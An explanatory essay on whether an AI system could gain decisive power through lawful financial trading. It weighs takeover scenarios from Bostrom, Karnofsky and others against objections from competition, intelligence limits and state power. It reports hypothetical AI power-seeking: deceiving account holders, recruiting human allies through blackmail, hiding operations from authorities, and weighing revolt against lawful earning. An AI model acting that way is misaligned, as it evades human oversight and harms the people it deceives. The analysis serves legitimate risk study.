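# Could an AI System Gain Decisive Power Through Legal Financial Markets?

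## What it would mean to gain power by lawful trading

Financial markets are the exchanges and dealer networks where people, companies and governments buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies, raw materials and contracts based on them. Computer programs have traded on these markets for decades. Some writers on AI risk suppose that a far more capable AI system could make a fortune there legally and then use the money to gain control over people, companies and states. The idea attracts attention because it seems to require only a trading account and better forecasts than everyone else's, without weapons or stolen passwords.

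Gaining power by lawful trading means buying and selling at prices that other people freely accept, then spending the proceeds on things that other people are willing to sell. This excludes theft, hacking, fraud and market manipulation. In law, manipulation means conduct intended to create an artificial price or a false impression of supply and demand.

### The chain of steps

Getting from a trading account to power takes five steps, and each can fail for its own reasons.

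1. **Access.** Someone opens an account with a broker, the firm that passes orders to an exchange, proves who they are and puts in some starting money.
2. **Profit.** The trader needs an edge, meaning an expected profit on each trade, as a percentage of its size, before trading costs. An edge of 0.5% on a $1,000 trade is worth $5 on average. If getting in and out of the trade costs $6, the trader loses money while being right about the price.
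3. **Growth.** The trader reinvests the profits. Turning $1 million into $900 billion takes about 20 doublings, which means 20 years at a return of 100% a year and about 75 years at 20%. Large orders also move prices against whoever places them, so a rate of return that holds for $1 million may not hold for $1 billion.
4. **Control.** Money in an account decides nothing by itself. The trader has to exchange it for control, the ability to decide what a company does, usually through votes, board seats or contracts, or for land, machines and other real assets.
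5. **Retention.** A government that dislikes the result can freeze accounts, order a sale or change the law. The trader has to keep control anyway.

Since every step depends on the ones before it, the probabilities multiply. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds about one time in three. At 50% a step, it succeeds about 3% of the time. These numbers are only illustrations, and people who take the danger seriously can fairly reply that the same general ability that earns trading profits might also help in negotiating a takeover or winning over a minister, so success at the early steps should raise the odds at the later ones. A trader can also try again after failing. A company that already earns billions from selling software can start partway through the chain, skipping the trading and going straight to buying control.

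### Who is trading, and for whom

"An AI gains power by trading" can describe three quite different situations.

In the most ordinary case, a trading firm uses AI as a tool. A fund might have a model read company reports and rank shares by expected return, while its staff choose the trades and its owners keep the gains. The AI changes how much the firm earns and how fast its money grows. Access, control and retention are much the same as for any other rich firm, and any resulting power belongs to the firm's owners.

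An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as placing orders, with little or no human approval of each step. It may trade for a principal, the person or company that it acts for and that legally owns what it buys. All five steps matter here, but the power ends up with the principal. This is a worry partly because the principal could become very powerful with a very small staff, and partly because a principal who is getting rich has little reason to look closely at how the agent makes the money.

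Writers on AI risk worry most about an AI system that has aims of its own and acts through a person or company. Having aims here means that the system's behaviour keeps pushing towards some outcome that nobody assigned to it, whether or not it has an inner life. For now, such a system cannot legally own property, so someone else must hold the account and the shares. That holder could keep the money at any step, so the system would have to keep them willing to cooperate, by paying or persuading them. If it deceived the holder or the broker about who was trading and why, it may well have done what a court would call fraud in a human, in which case the trading would no longer be lawful.

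Evidence about profit and growth applies to all three situations, since a good forecast earns the same in a market whoever made it. On control and retention, the history of rich people and large firms is a decent guide to what a principal with a very good trading agent could do. It is a weaker guide to what an AI with its own aims could do, because the AI would start without the legal standing that every human tycoon has had.

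### How the basic instruments work

To illustrate the market terms, suppose a company has 1,000 shares, each trading at $100, and a trader named Ana has $1,000.

A share is part-ownership of the company, usually with a vote. Ana buys 10 shares, which give her 1% of the company and, if each share carries one vote, 1% of the votes. If the price rises to $110, she gains $100, or 10%.

Leverage means trading with borrowed money, or with contracts that need only a small deposit. Ana borrows another $1,000 from her broker and buys 20 shares. If the price rises to $110, she earns $200 before interest, which is 20% of her own money. If it falls to $50, her shares are worth $1,000 and she owes $1,000, so she has lost all the money she put in. Before the price falls that far, her broker will demand more cash and sell her shares if she cannot pay.

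In a short sale, a trader profits if the price falls. Ana borrows 10 shares, sells them for $100 each and promises to return 10 shares later. If the price falls to $90, she buys them back for $900 and keeps $100, less a fee to the lender. If it rises to $200, the 10 shares cost her $2,000. A short seller's loss has no limit, whereas someone who buys a share outright can lose only what they paid. When many short sellers have to buy at once, their buying drives the price up further, which traders call a squeeze.

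A futures contract is an agreement to trade something at a fixed price on a later date. Suppose Ana agrees to buy 100 shares in three months at $100 each, and another trader, Ben, agrees to sell them. The contract covers $10,000 of shares, but for now each of them only puts down a deposit called margin, here 10%, or $1,000. If the share price rises to $105, Ana gains $500, half her deposit. If it falls to $90, she loses the whole deposit. A trader's percentage gain or loss on the deposit equals the percentage change in price multiplied by the leverage, which is the contract's value divided by the deposit. Here the leverage is ten, so a 10% move against either trader wipes out that trader's deposit.

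Ana and Ben do not have to trust each other, because a clearing house acts as seller to Ana and as buyer to Ben, and guarantees that each trade is honoured. At the end of each day, it moves that day's gain from the loser's account to the winner's. If Ana cannot cover a loss, the clearing house closes her contract, uses her deposit to pay what she owes, and draws on reserves if the deposit falls short.

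The clearing house can also raise the margin at short notice. If it goes from 10% to 20%, Ana must find another $1,000 that day, even though the price has not moved, or give up the contract. A trader with borrowed money can therefore be right about where a price is going and still lose the position, because somebody else sets the terms on which she may hold it. Unlike shares, a futures contract of any size also gives Ana no vote in the company.

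### Wealth and decisive power

Decisive power means control over enough real assets, institutions or force that no coalition of others could reverse it, even one that included governments, courts, banks, armies and rival companies. A person who owns every share in a port company controls the port but does not have decisive power, because a parliament can take the port away with one statute.

The sensible reading of "could" in the definition is that a coalition must be strong enough to reverse someone's control and must also notice and agree to act in time. This is why secrecy and political influence matter to the question along with money. A trader can also be dangerous without gaining decisive power. An AI agent with $50 billion and poor supervision could do a great deal of damage before a government stopped it.

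Great wealth, by contrast, is mostly a set of legal claims valued at the latest market price. It lasts as long as courts and registries honour the claims and other people want to buy them. The fortune of Elon Musk, who runs the rocket and AI company SpaceX, shows how loosely this valuation is tied to what its owner can do, since a change in a share price does not by itself give anyone an extra vote, rocket or employee. The Business Times' *SpaceX IPO makes Elon Musk the world’s first trillionaire* (2026) put his SpaceX stake, the bulk of the fortune, at roughly $866 billion in June 2026, when the company first sold shares to the public. Compton's *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune* (2026) reported that the fortune was back below $1 trillion less than two weeks after passing it. The Straits Times' *Musk is a trillionaire again as SpaceX claws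 back post-IPO slump* (2026) reported that it rose by $65 billion on 5 October, to $1.04 trillion.

### How large the sums are

Buying all the world's listed shares and bonds would cost more than $300 trillion at 2025 values. SIFMA (2026), the trade association of the US securities industry, valued the shares at $157.8 trillion and the bonds at $160.7 trillion, of which the United States accounted for $68.9 trillion and $61.2 trillion respectively. WFE, the World Federation of Exchanges, separately put the shares at $151.94 trillion at the end of 2025. The two share totals differ by about 4%, which is close enough for a rough measure of scale.

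BlackRock, the world's biggest asset manager, had $15.49 trillion of other people's money under management on 30 September 2026, according to Reuters' *BlackRock profit jumps as resilient markets lift fees* (2026). Its own profit for the preceding three months was $1.66 billion, or about one dollar for every $9,300 it managed. The largest private fortune, Musk's, is far smaller, but he owns it. NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026) put it at more than $900 billion on 3 December, citing the Bloomberg Billionaires Index.

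For governments, the useful comparison is yearly spending. According to Treasury figures reported in *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (Burns, 2026), the US federal government spent $7.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, including $917 billion on defence. It took in $5.40 trillion and borrowed to cover the gap.

Spending on AI now approaches the scale of that defence budget. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) added up five companies' capital spending plans for 2026, which cover data centres, chips and other equipment. The total was as much as $828 billion. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion. In *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, Chang (2026)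 gave a total above $720 billion for the first four, nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

| What is measured | Size | Compared with the largest fortune | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World bonds, 2025 | $160.7 trillion | about 180 times | SIFMA |
| World listed shares, 2025 | $157.8 trillion | about 175 times | SIFMA |
| Client money at BlackRock, September 2026 | $15.49 trillion | about 17 times | Reuters |
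| US federal spending, fiscal 2026 | $7.40 trillion a year | about 8 times | Burns |
| US defence spending, fiscal 2026 | $917 billion a year | about equal | Burns |
| Largest private fortune, December 2026 | over $900 billion | 1 | NEWSru.co.il |
| Capital spending by five AI builders, 2026 | up to $828 billion a year | about nine-tenths | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

The rows marked "a year" deserve extra weight because a state collects taxes every year, while a fortune can be spent only once. Selling everything Musk owns would push the price down, but even at the quoted price, the proceeds would pay for about one year of US defence or about six and a half weeks of all federal spending.

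The same money goes much further against companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the $828 billion exceeds the market value of ExxonMobil, so the largest fortune, on paper, does too. But buying half of all US listed shares would cost more than $34 trillion, or some 38 fortunes of that size, even before the buyer's own orders raised the price. Computing power might be the asset that an ambitious AI system wants most, but cornering it by outspending others would also be expensive. Matching the five companies' spending plans for 2026 alone would use up most of the largest fortune, and four of the five spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

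## The case that an AI could trade its way to power

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included money-making among the "superpowers" that could let an AI take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists six of them: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Economic productivity is on the list because an AI that is very good at producing wealth can spend it on influence, equipment and other people's labour.

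### Bostrom's version: ability first, money second

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. To have his economic superpower, an AI would have to be more productive than everyone else put together, including their AI systems. A hedge fund can get rich with a much smaller advantage, since it only has to be right slightly more often than whoever takes the other side of its trades.

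An AI like that could clearly buy a great deal of influence. It is harder to explain how it would get so far ahead, and Bostrom's explanation has little to do with markets. In his scenario, researchers build an early AI that gradually becomes the main force in improving itself. Its ability then rises very quickly, and it plans in secret and acts only after that. Bostrom concludes that "in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safety measures, such an AI would probably reshape the world to suit its goals, according to a reader's notes on the chapter, posted as *Superintelligence* (2020). Several rival AIs of similar ability would break the first condition.

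In the reading group's discussion, one participant worried about an AI that was good only at trading shares. If it made trillions of dollars, its owners would still fall well short of ruling the world, but they could fund research into a more general and more powerful AI. Another participant observed that such a system would grow by hiring labour instead of doing the work itself, and that the scenario still depends on one AI being much better than its competitors. This scenario is closer to lawful trading than Bostrom's, because his AI could also hack and manipulate people and would have no particular reason to stay within the law.

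The reading group's summary also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to that between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. In a market, a better mind could learn more from a company's accounts than any human analyst, but it would still not know that an earthquake was coming next month.

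### Karnofsky's version: hundreds of millions of skilled workers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that the danger does not depend on superintelligence. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, assumes only an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running a single copy, so the developer could use the same hardware to run a huge number of copies.

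His figures were 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run it. The number of operations used in training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky wrote that each copy of an AI "might have skills comparable to those of unusually highly paid humans", such as quantitative traders, who trade using statistical models. The copies could spend their earnings on hardware to run more copies and earn more. He conceded that it was hard to predict how quickly they would profit from trading, but thought they could plausibly build up enormous resources in a short time. They might end up with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

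AIs cannot own anything, so they would rely on human allies, who would rent servers and buy property in their own names. The AIs would give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money. Karnofsky suggested that to an outsider the operation might look like a group of people renting servers for quantitative trading. Some of his ways of recruiting allies, such as blackmail and deception, are illegal. In his scenario for a world that runs few AIs, a lone AI gets started by hacking, which is also illegal. A lawful version would need allies who knew what they were joining and computers whose owners had agreed to the arrangement.

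Karnofsky's argument better supports the claim that AIs could become rich than the claim that they would do so by trading. If 300 million copies each earned $50,000 a year from ordinary work, such as writing software, they would bring in $15 trillion, about twice what the US federal government spends. Pay would surely fall as so many workers arrived, but the world has many different jobs for them to do. Extra copies would add less to trading profits. If a share is worth $102 and sells for $100, the first few copies to notice will buy it until the price reaches $102, leaving no profit for the rest.

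### Would the first owner keep it quiet?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, has argued that a company with a superhuman AI would use it to trade in the financial markets before doing anything else with it. In a March 2026 social media post, quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), he wrote that markets would "almost by definition" be the easiest place to make money fast from such a system. He wrote that the first laboratory to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work, "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". He added that this "beats charging for API access", meaning charging other companies to build the model into their own software.

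Before today's chatbots existed, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a firm in *Fund UberTool?* that sells a few minor patents, keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to build ever better tools. Hanson was wary of the plan. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been big enough to change the world's growth rate substantially.

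Mollick's reasoning about incentives is sound. A trading strategy loses value once other people use it, and a lab that sells its best model also sells it to other traders. But "almost by definition" assumes a lot. An AI can be better than any individual expert at most tasks and still fail to beat a market price, which pools the judgment of thousands of experts and their computers.

So far, the leading companies have mostly kept selling their models. Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026) called Anthropic's newly launched Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, where AGI means a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Anthropic put that model on public sale. This counts somewhat against the secrecy argument, but that argument is about a superhuman system, and a company can sell its second-best model while trading with its best.

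Companies may also start to hold models back for reasons unrelated to trading. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable models. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* considers whether a laboratory could reserve its best model for building its own software products and outcompete established software firms. Doing so would probably destroy the laboratory's API revenue, as would withdrawing its models to trade. Because a laboratory might withhold a model for safety or commercial reasons, an unreleased model is weak evidence of a secret trading operation.

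In *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*, Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine (2025) joked that the AI business model is to build a superintelligence, ask it how to make money and do what it says. The answers he imagined included internet advertising, buying up pest-control companies and stealing everyone's cryptocurrency. An owner who asks only how to make money may well get an answer that is illegal or has nothing to do with trading.

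### How fast the money would grow

The case for trading depends on compounding. Turning $10 million into $1 trillion means multiplying it by 100,000. At a return of *r* per period, this takes ln(100,000) ÷ ln(1 + *r*) periods, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 17 years at 100% a year, or about 10 years at 10% a month.

| Return, if size never lowers it | Time from $10 million to $1 billion | Time from $10 million to $1 trillion | Profit needed in the final 12 months |
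|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 25 years | 63 years | $167 billion |
| 100% a year | 7 years | 17 years | $500 billion |
| 10% a month | 4 years | 10 years | $681 billion |

The starting sum matters less than setbacks do. A company that begins with $1 billion has a hundred times as much money as one that begins with $10 million, but if both grow at 100% a year, it would reach $1 trillion less than seven years sooner. A year in which the trader lost half its money would put it two years behind schedule, and a total loss would end the attempt. Taxes and payments to human helpers would also slow growth. If they took 30% of each year's gains, annual growth would fall from 100% to 70%, and going from $10 million to $1 trillion would take about 22 years.

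The last column of the table makes the story hard to believe. *The Awakening Marketplace*, an essay arguing that a superintelligence might get rich by trading shares, cites James Simons, founder of the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies, as an example of what computers can already do. Simons earned an estimated $1.5 billion in 2005, $1.7 billion in 2006 and $2.8 billion in 2007. A trader doubling its money every year would have to earn about 180 times as much as Simons did in his best year to get from $500 billion to $1 trillion. If it could double its money only until it had $10 billion, and could then earn no more than $10 billion a year, it would take 10 years to reach $10 billion and at least another 99 to reach $1 trillion.

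Small differences in how growth is described can also greatly change the time needed to catch up. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* describes an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, and calculates that the employee would catch up in 13 years with a yearly growth rate twice as high as the fund's. That is correct if the employee's money multiplies by twice as much as the fund's each year, for example by 2.2 when the fund's multiplies by 1.1. If "twice as high" means a return of 20% against the fund's 10%, catching up takes about 106 years.

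The essay's main point is that the employee's wealth is greater than their bank balance. Someone who knows the fund's secret strategies might be taking closer to 10% of its total wealth, because much of a fund's value lies in its ability to beat the market. Likewise, an AI system that can trade well has its most valuable asset, its trading ability, in its own files. Investors might give billions to someone with such a system, which would let the trader skip the early years of compounding. However, a human employee who took an employer's secret strategies could expect a lawsuit, and a lawful trader would need strategies it was entitled to use.

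### What the case depends on

All these versions assume that markets reward good predictions. Up to a point they do, and the trader doesn't have to persuade anyone or build anything. Sceptics reply that prices already reflect most of what anyone can know, so extra intelligence would soon stop adding profit. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, makes a similar argument about intelligence in general, that how fast an AI can advance depends on how difficult the particular tasks are. The trading record so far is also a problem for that assumption about markets. In a test described in Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders?* (2026), Gemini and Grok got the direction of stocks and bonds wrong more than half the time, though both still made money because they gained more on the trades they got right.

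In this argument, an AI differs most clearly from a human trader because it can be copied. Training a person takes decades, but anyone with a model's files and enough computers can run a thousand copies within hours. The objection from competition applies here because rivals can run thousands of copies of their own models and take the other side of the trades. People who expect AI wealth to come mainly from work and ownership accept that copying is powerful, but think the copies would earn more doing almost anything other than trading.

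The growth table assumes that returns stay the same as the fortune grows, and objections about market size challenge that assumption. A trader whose returns are shrinking can respond by borrowing, or by trying to buy so much of one asset that others have to pay the trader's price. Past attempts of that kind are evidence about whether a fortune can keep compounding after a sudden demand for more margin. Manipulation law also limits growth, because a trader big enough to move prices has to be careful about its reasons for moving them.

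Finally, the AI would have to use its money to gain power. Money is well suited to this because almost everyone accepts it without asking what the buyer plans to do next. *by default capital will matter more than ever after agi* argues that money would stay useful even if AIs could do nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than people. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* adds that most owners could lose their property through due process, without any violence, if laws became too complex and finance too full of loopholes.

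The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, described how AI companies might turn an economic lead into political power without trading. In his scenario, governments desperate for growth give the companies favourable rules, which help them buy other firms until they have absorbed much of the world economy, including energy and logistics. They can then punish a country or a company by cutting off software it needs. Carvalho presented this as an unlikely but very bad outcome, and noted that it depends on how easily competitors can catch up with the leading models.

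Critics of this last premise say a shareholder's legal rights may not amount to control, and a state can take back what a trader has bought. One member of the Bostrom reading group thought governments would close the stock markets before letting a single trader dominate them. Whether governments would act in time depends partly on who notices the trader. Even a trader that doubled its money every year would need about ten years to grow from a billion to a trillion, and it would have to stay hidden or persuade the authorities to leave it alone throughout.

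## The case that rivals and governments would stop it

Sceptics doubt that an AI could trade its way to decisive power for three main reasons: competitors would catch up with it, being cleverer would not automatically make it powerful, and governments could stop honouring its wealth. Competition mainly limits profit and growth, while the other two objections concern whether the AI could gain control and keep what it had gained. An AI that overcame one of these obstacles could still fail because of another.

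### Competitors would catch up

*Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a forum post, predicts that a company that found a potion to make its employees work ten times faster would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought it. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have disagreed since 2008 about whether advances in AI would leak in this way.

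*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts and the transcript of their 2011 debate at Jane Street, a trading firm. Yudkowsky imagined a small team that combines published research with a few insights of its own and builds an AI able to rewrite its own code. He expected its ability to rise sharply within "weeks or hours", according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Hanson thought progress comes from many small improvements in many places. A team might have thirty insights that its rivals lack, but the rivals would have thirty others, and both sets would leak. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, when 20 fewer people had an opinion.

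Yudkowsky used trading firms as evidence that companies can keep secrets. He knew of no group of leading trading firms that shared innovations among themselves while hiding them from everyone else. Hanson replied that companies knowingly accept some leaks, for example by moving to Silicon Valley or sending staff to conferences, because they also learn from other companies' leaks. Finance supports Yudkowsky's argument better than most industries do, because a trading firm has no product that a rival can buy and take apart. But secrecy only prevents copying, so a rival's AI could still find the same underpriced share independently and take the profit.

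Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed how large a lead would have to be. Yudkowsky cited an analysis suggesting that whoever could run computer models of human brains 10% faster than anyone else would soon control the whole market for them. Hanson answered that even being twice as good at one thing is not often a big advantage. Yudkowsky conceded that this was true "in real life, but only because the market is inefficient". He had mentioned a study in which the least productive factories took ten years to go out of business. In financial markets, slower competitors lose out much sooner. When news breaks, the trader who reacts a moment sooner can take most of the profit on that trade, although a rival may be quicker the next time.

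The best reply to Hanson is that a short lead may be enough if its owner grows quickly while it lasts. Hanson agreed that, other things being equal, a faster jump in ability makes it more likely that one project pulls far ahead. But a trader would need extreme growth. A trader that doubles its money every year would only double it once during a one-year lead. To turn $10 million into $1 trillion in that year, it would have to make about 4.7% every trading day. If it started with $1 billion, it would need about 2.8% a day. A one-year lead would be more dangerous if the owner used it to build a better AI, because that could extend the lead.

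In a later post, *AI risk again*, Hanson (2023) wrote that a runaway AI would have to keep other projects from using its key innovation throughout its rapid growth and manage the coordination problems of an enormous organisation. He did not assume that every AI would stay obedient. Managers already run companies partly for their own benefit, and competition keeps the cost to owners tolerable. He thought people could live with costs two or four times as high, even if some AI ventures occasionally suffered the equivalent of a coup, provided that each venture was a small part of the economy. On this view, an AI trading firm could escape its owners' control without endangering everyone else.

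### Could equal competitors still produce one winner?

Competition might end even if nobody starts with an advantage. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, describes a scenario in which everyone gets the same powerful AI at the same moment and tells it to earn the highest possible return. The agents try different ideas, and those that get lucky buy into industries that are expensive to enter, such as advanced chip manufacturing. They set prices just low enough to discourage newcomers, then use the profits to enter or buy up the next most profitable industry.

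Large human companies often become slow and careless. The post argues that an AI company would not, because it could copy its managers whenever it needed more of their attention. The fastest-growing company would therefore keep absorbing others until it owned nearly everything.

Early luck alone would not soon leave one company with nearly everything. Suppose 1,024 agents start with equal sums, and each has an even chance every year of gaining 40% or gaining nothing. After ten years, we would expect one of them to have gained every year. It would have about 29 times its starting money, but the average agent would have about six times, so the luckiest would own less than half a percent of the total. For one company to own nearly everything in a reasonable time, being large must also help it grow faster.

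That may be true of chip factories, where the cost of entry keeps rivals out. It is much less plausible for trading, because the more a trader buys or sells, the further it moves prices against itself. If many agents use the same strategy, they also compete away its profit. The post is therefore a better argument that AI companies could come to own most of the economy than that one of them could do so by trading.

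Even then, the resulting company would not necessarily belong to one person or serve one AI's aims. The post describes a "mix of shareholders" that grows as the company merges with others. Some people would own almost no shares, and those whose agents did well early would have enormous stakes. Towards the end, the post also drops its assumption of equal access and suggests that the biggest advantage may go to whoever builds the AI first. The dispute then returns to how long a leading laboratory could keep its lead.

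### Being cleverer might not bring much power

Ernest Davis's objection to Bostrom would apply even if an AI had no serious rivals. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular increase in power. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) replied that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. He also doubted that an AI could easily outsmart eight billion people who objected to its plans, and argued that greater speed by itself only saves time, because a machine one-tenth as fast can do all the same things in ten times as long.

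MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) answered that a fast AI is dangerous because it saves time. An AI that thought a million times faster than a human could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. MIRI compared this to sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, and suggested that such a person could conceivably gain dominant wealth and power. It also denied that Bostrom's case needs an all-powerful AI, since humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite the many things we cannot do.

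MIRI's comparison with a time traveller works better for inventing than for trading. The traveller could sell medicines and machines that nobody else knew how to make, and might also remember which harvests had failed. A fast AI could invent things too, but it wouldn't know how next year's harvest would turn out. Thinking for the equivalent of 115 years could help it analyse the information available now, but it would still have to wait for a company to publish its next accounts.

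An audience member at Jane Street raised a similar problem, arguing that an AI trying to "make all the money in the world" would have to learn how every exchange works, including its software bugs, and would sometimes have to ask the people who run it. However fast the AI thought, it could only trade at the speed of the exchanges. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently capable AI could build its own infrastructure, perhaps by ordering custom proteins that a laboratory would deliver within 72 hours. An AI able to do that might be extremely dangerous, but it would have little need for financial markets.

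The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) made a newer version of Davis's objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He argued that people become powerful mainly by having the authority and trust to make many others cooperate with them. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, whereas nobody thinks the best physicists run the world. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel expected automated firms to outcompete others "in normal capitalist ways", without any single AI outthinking everyone.

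*AI is not normal technology*, another 2026 post, replied that powerful people use exceptional intelligence by hiring physicists. An AI could likewise hire people and other AIs. One reader of Patel's essay added that thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue a shared goal without the rivalries that make humans hard to organise. This would be an advantage, but only for cooperation among the copies. They would still have to persuade or pay the people who own ports, run ministries and approve takeovers.

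Davis's objection looks weakest for trading, because markets pay directly for good predictions. A trader who is right about a price before others can profit from strangers who have never heard of them, while a scientist with a correct theory may need years to convince colleagues, and an inventor has to find investors and customers. Speaking at Jane Street, Hanson said that the firm's employees were useful not just because they were smart but because they had learned particular jobs. Yudkowsky answered that the firm had to start with very smart people before teaching them those jobs, and guessed that it would fall in the rankings of financial firms if its staff's IQs were 30 points lower.

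Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly, as earlier technologies did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe "a long causal chain" between better AI and its effects. For example, a hospital may have to retrain its staff before it benefits from a new model. The chain is unusually short in trading, because an exchange will accept a better-informed order without changing how it works.

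But good predictions only solve the problem of making money. A trader who wants to run a company or influence a government also needs the cooperation that Patel described. Money can buy a lot of cooperation, even from people who distrust the buyer, but buying enough to withstand a hostile coalition is much harder, and better price forecasts would not help much.

### Wealth in securities depends on the state

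Shares are legal claims, so they last only as long as registers record them and courts enforce them. If the courts stopped working, a share certificate would be nearly useless, whereas a cargo ship could still carry goods, even if its owner had trouble keeping it. Someone who gets rich by trading therefore depends on the state in an unusually direct way.

In November 2014, a participant in the *Superintelligence 8* reading group worried that an AI could make trillions from shares. Another participant replied that the world would sooner close its stock markets permanently than let one trader become so dominant. Anyone buying shares would then have to appear in person and sign paper documents, "in blood so they can check you are not a robot".

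People obey the rules of a market because they find it useful, and they would have little reason to keep it open if one trader took almost all the gains. Closing the exchanges would hurt that trader in particular, because the trader would lose its income and the easiest way to turn its shares into cash.

Still, closing a market does not take away what someone has already bought. An owner with 60% of a company's votes could still choose its directors the day after the exchange closed. To remove that control, a government would have to cancel the shares, suspend the votes or force a sale. This is one reason to worry more about a trader that has already bought companies. Another participant in the reading group was more concerned about an AI that ran a shipping business, because it would know how to act in the physical world.

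A state can usually act against shares listed in its own market without waiting for other governments to agree. The reading group discussed how difficult international agreements on AI would be, and one participant recalled that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear technology because it expected to be outvoted. The United States accounts for about 44% of the world's listed shares by value, according to SIFMA, so the US government could do great damage to a global trader without a treaty.

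The reading-group argument is weaker on timing. The participant who feared the AI trader had warned that it might be impossible to stop such a system "before it's too late" if it worked inside an accepted institution such as a hedge fund. A government that sees a fund making a few billion dollars a year has no obvious reason to close the stock market. By the time the danger was clear, the fund might have spread its wealth across many companies and countries. Hanson listed antitrust action among the things that can stop one competitor from dominating, and Yudkowsky added that its effect depends on how well the authorities monitor competitors and how quickly and effectively they enforce the rules. Disclosure rules therefore matter as much as the power to seize assets.

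A rich trader might also have political protection. A commenter on the LessWrong post about competing agents warned that a dominant company could use its wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain it. Even without bribes, a government might hesitate to close a fund that managed the pensions of millions of voters, because closing it would hurt them too.

Such a trader would need to change the law selectively, so that officials made exceptions for it but still enforced everyone else's obligations to it. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* names free markets and the rule of law among the assumptions behind economic predictions about advanced AI, and calls such assumptions "highly dubious". If those assumptions failed, a lawful trader would be among the first to suffer, because the courts that restrain it also protect its property. Officials who can make exceptions can usually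 withdraw them, so the trader would have to keep their support for as long as its wealth consisted mainly of legal claims.

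## The case that lawful AI wealth would come from work and ownership

An AI system might become rich by selling its work and using the income to buy productive assets, without beating the market. A trader who buys an underpriced share gains only what the seller gives up. But an AI that redesigns a factory to make 5% more from the same materials creates new value, so the owner can pay for the redesign and still profit.

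Owning things takes even less skill. Anyone with a small slice of every company gets richer as the economy grows, but so do other shareholders. If the value of all companies rose by 30% a year, $10 million would become about $138 million in ten years and would still buy the same fraction of them. An owner who wants power has to get richer faster than other owners or start with a large share. *by default capital will matter more than ever after agi* raises the second possibility and warns that AI could widen existing imbalances of power and then make them permanent. If AIs did nearly all work better than people, anyone who owned little could no longer catch up by working.

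### Why an AI might prefer to earn its money

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that even an AI with aims of its own would often get more of what it wants by earning money than by theft or revolt. His argument appears in a comment on Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), an essay about when an AI would have good reason to seize power. Barnett imagines an AI that cares only about paperclips. It could sell its services and use the money to buy a huge number of them. A war would use up resources, and the AI might lose and be shut down. Barnett also doubts that AIs would unite against humans. He thinks any war for control of the world would more likely be between mixed groups of humans and AIs.

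Suppose an AI could lawfully get a tenth of what it wants, while a successful revolt would get it everything and a failed one nothing. Revolt is then the better gamble only if its chance of success is above 10%. A more capable AI would be more likely to succeed in a revolt, but it would probably also earn more lawfully.

At present, whatever an AI earns goes to someone else. Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) therefore proposes that governments consider letting capable AI agents own property, sign contracts and bring legal claims. An AI that could pursue its aims openly would have less reason to hide them.

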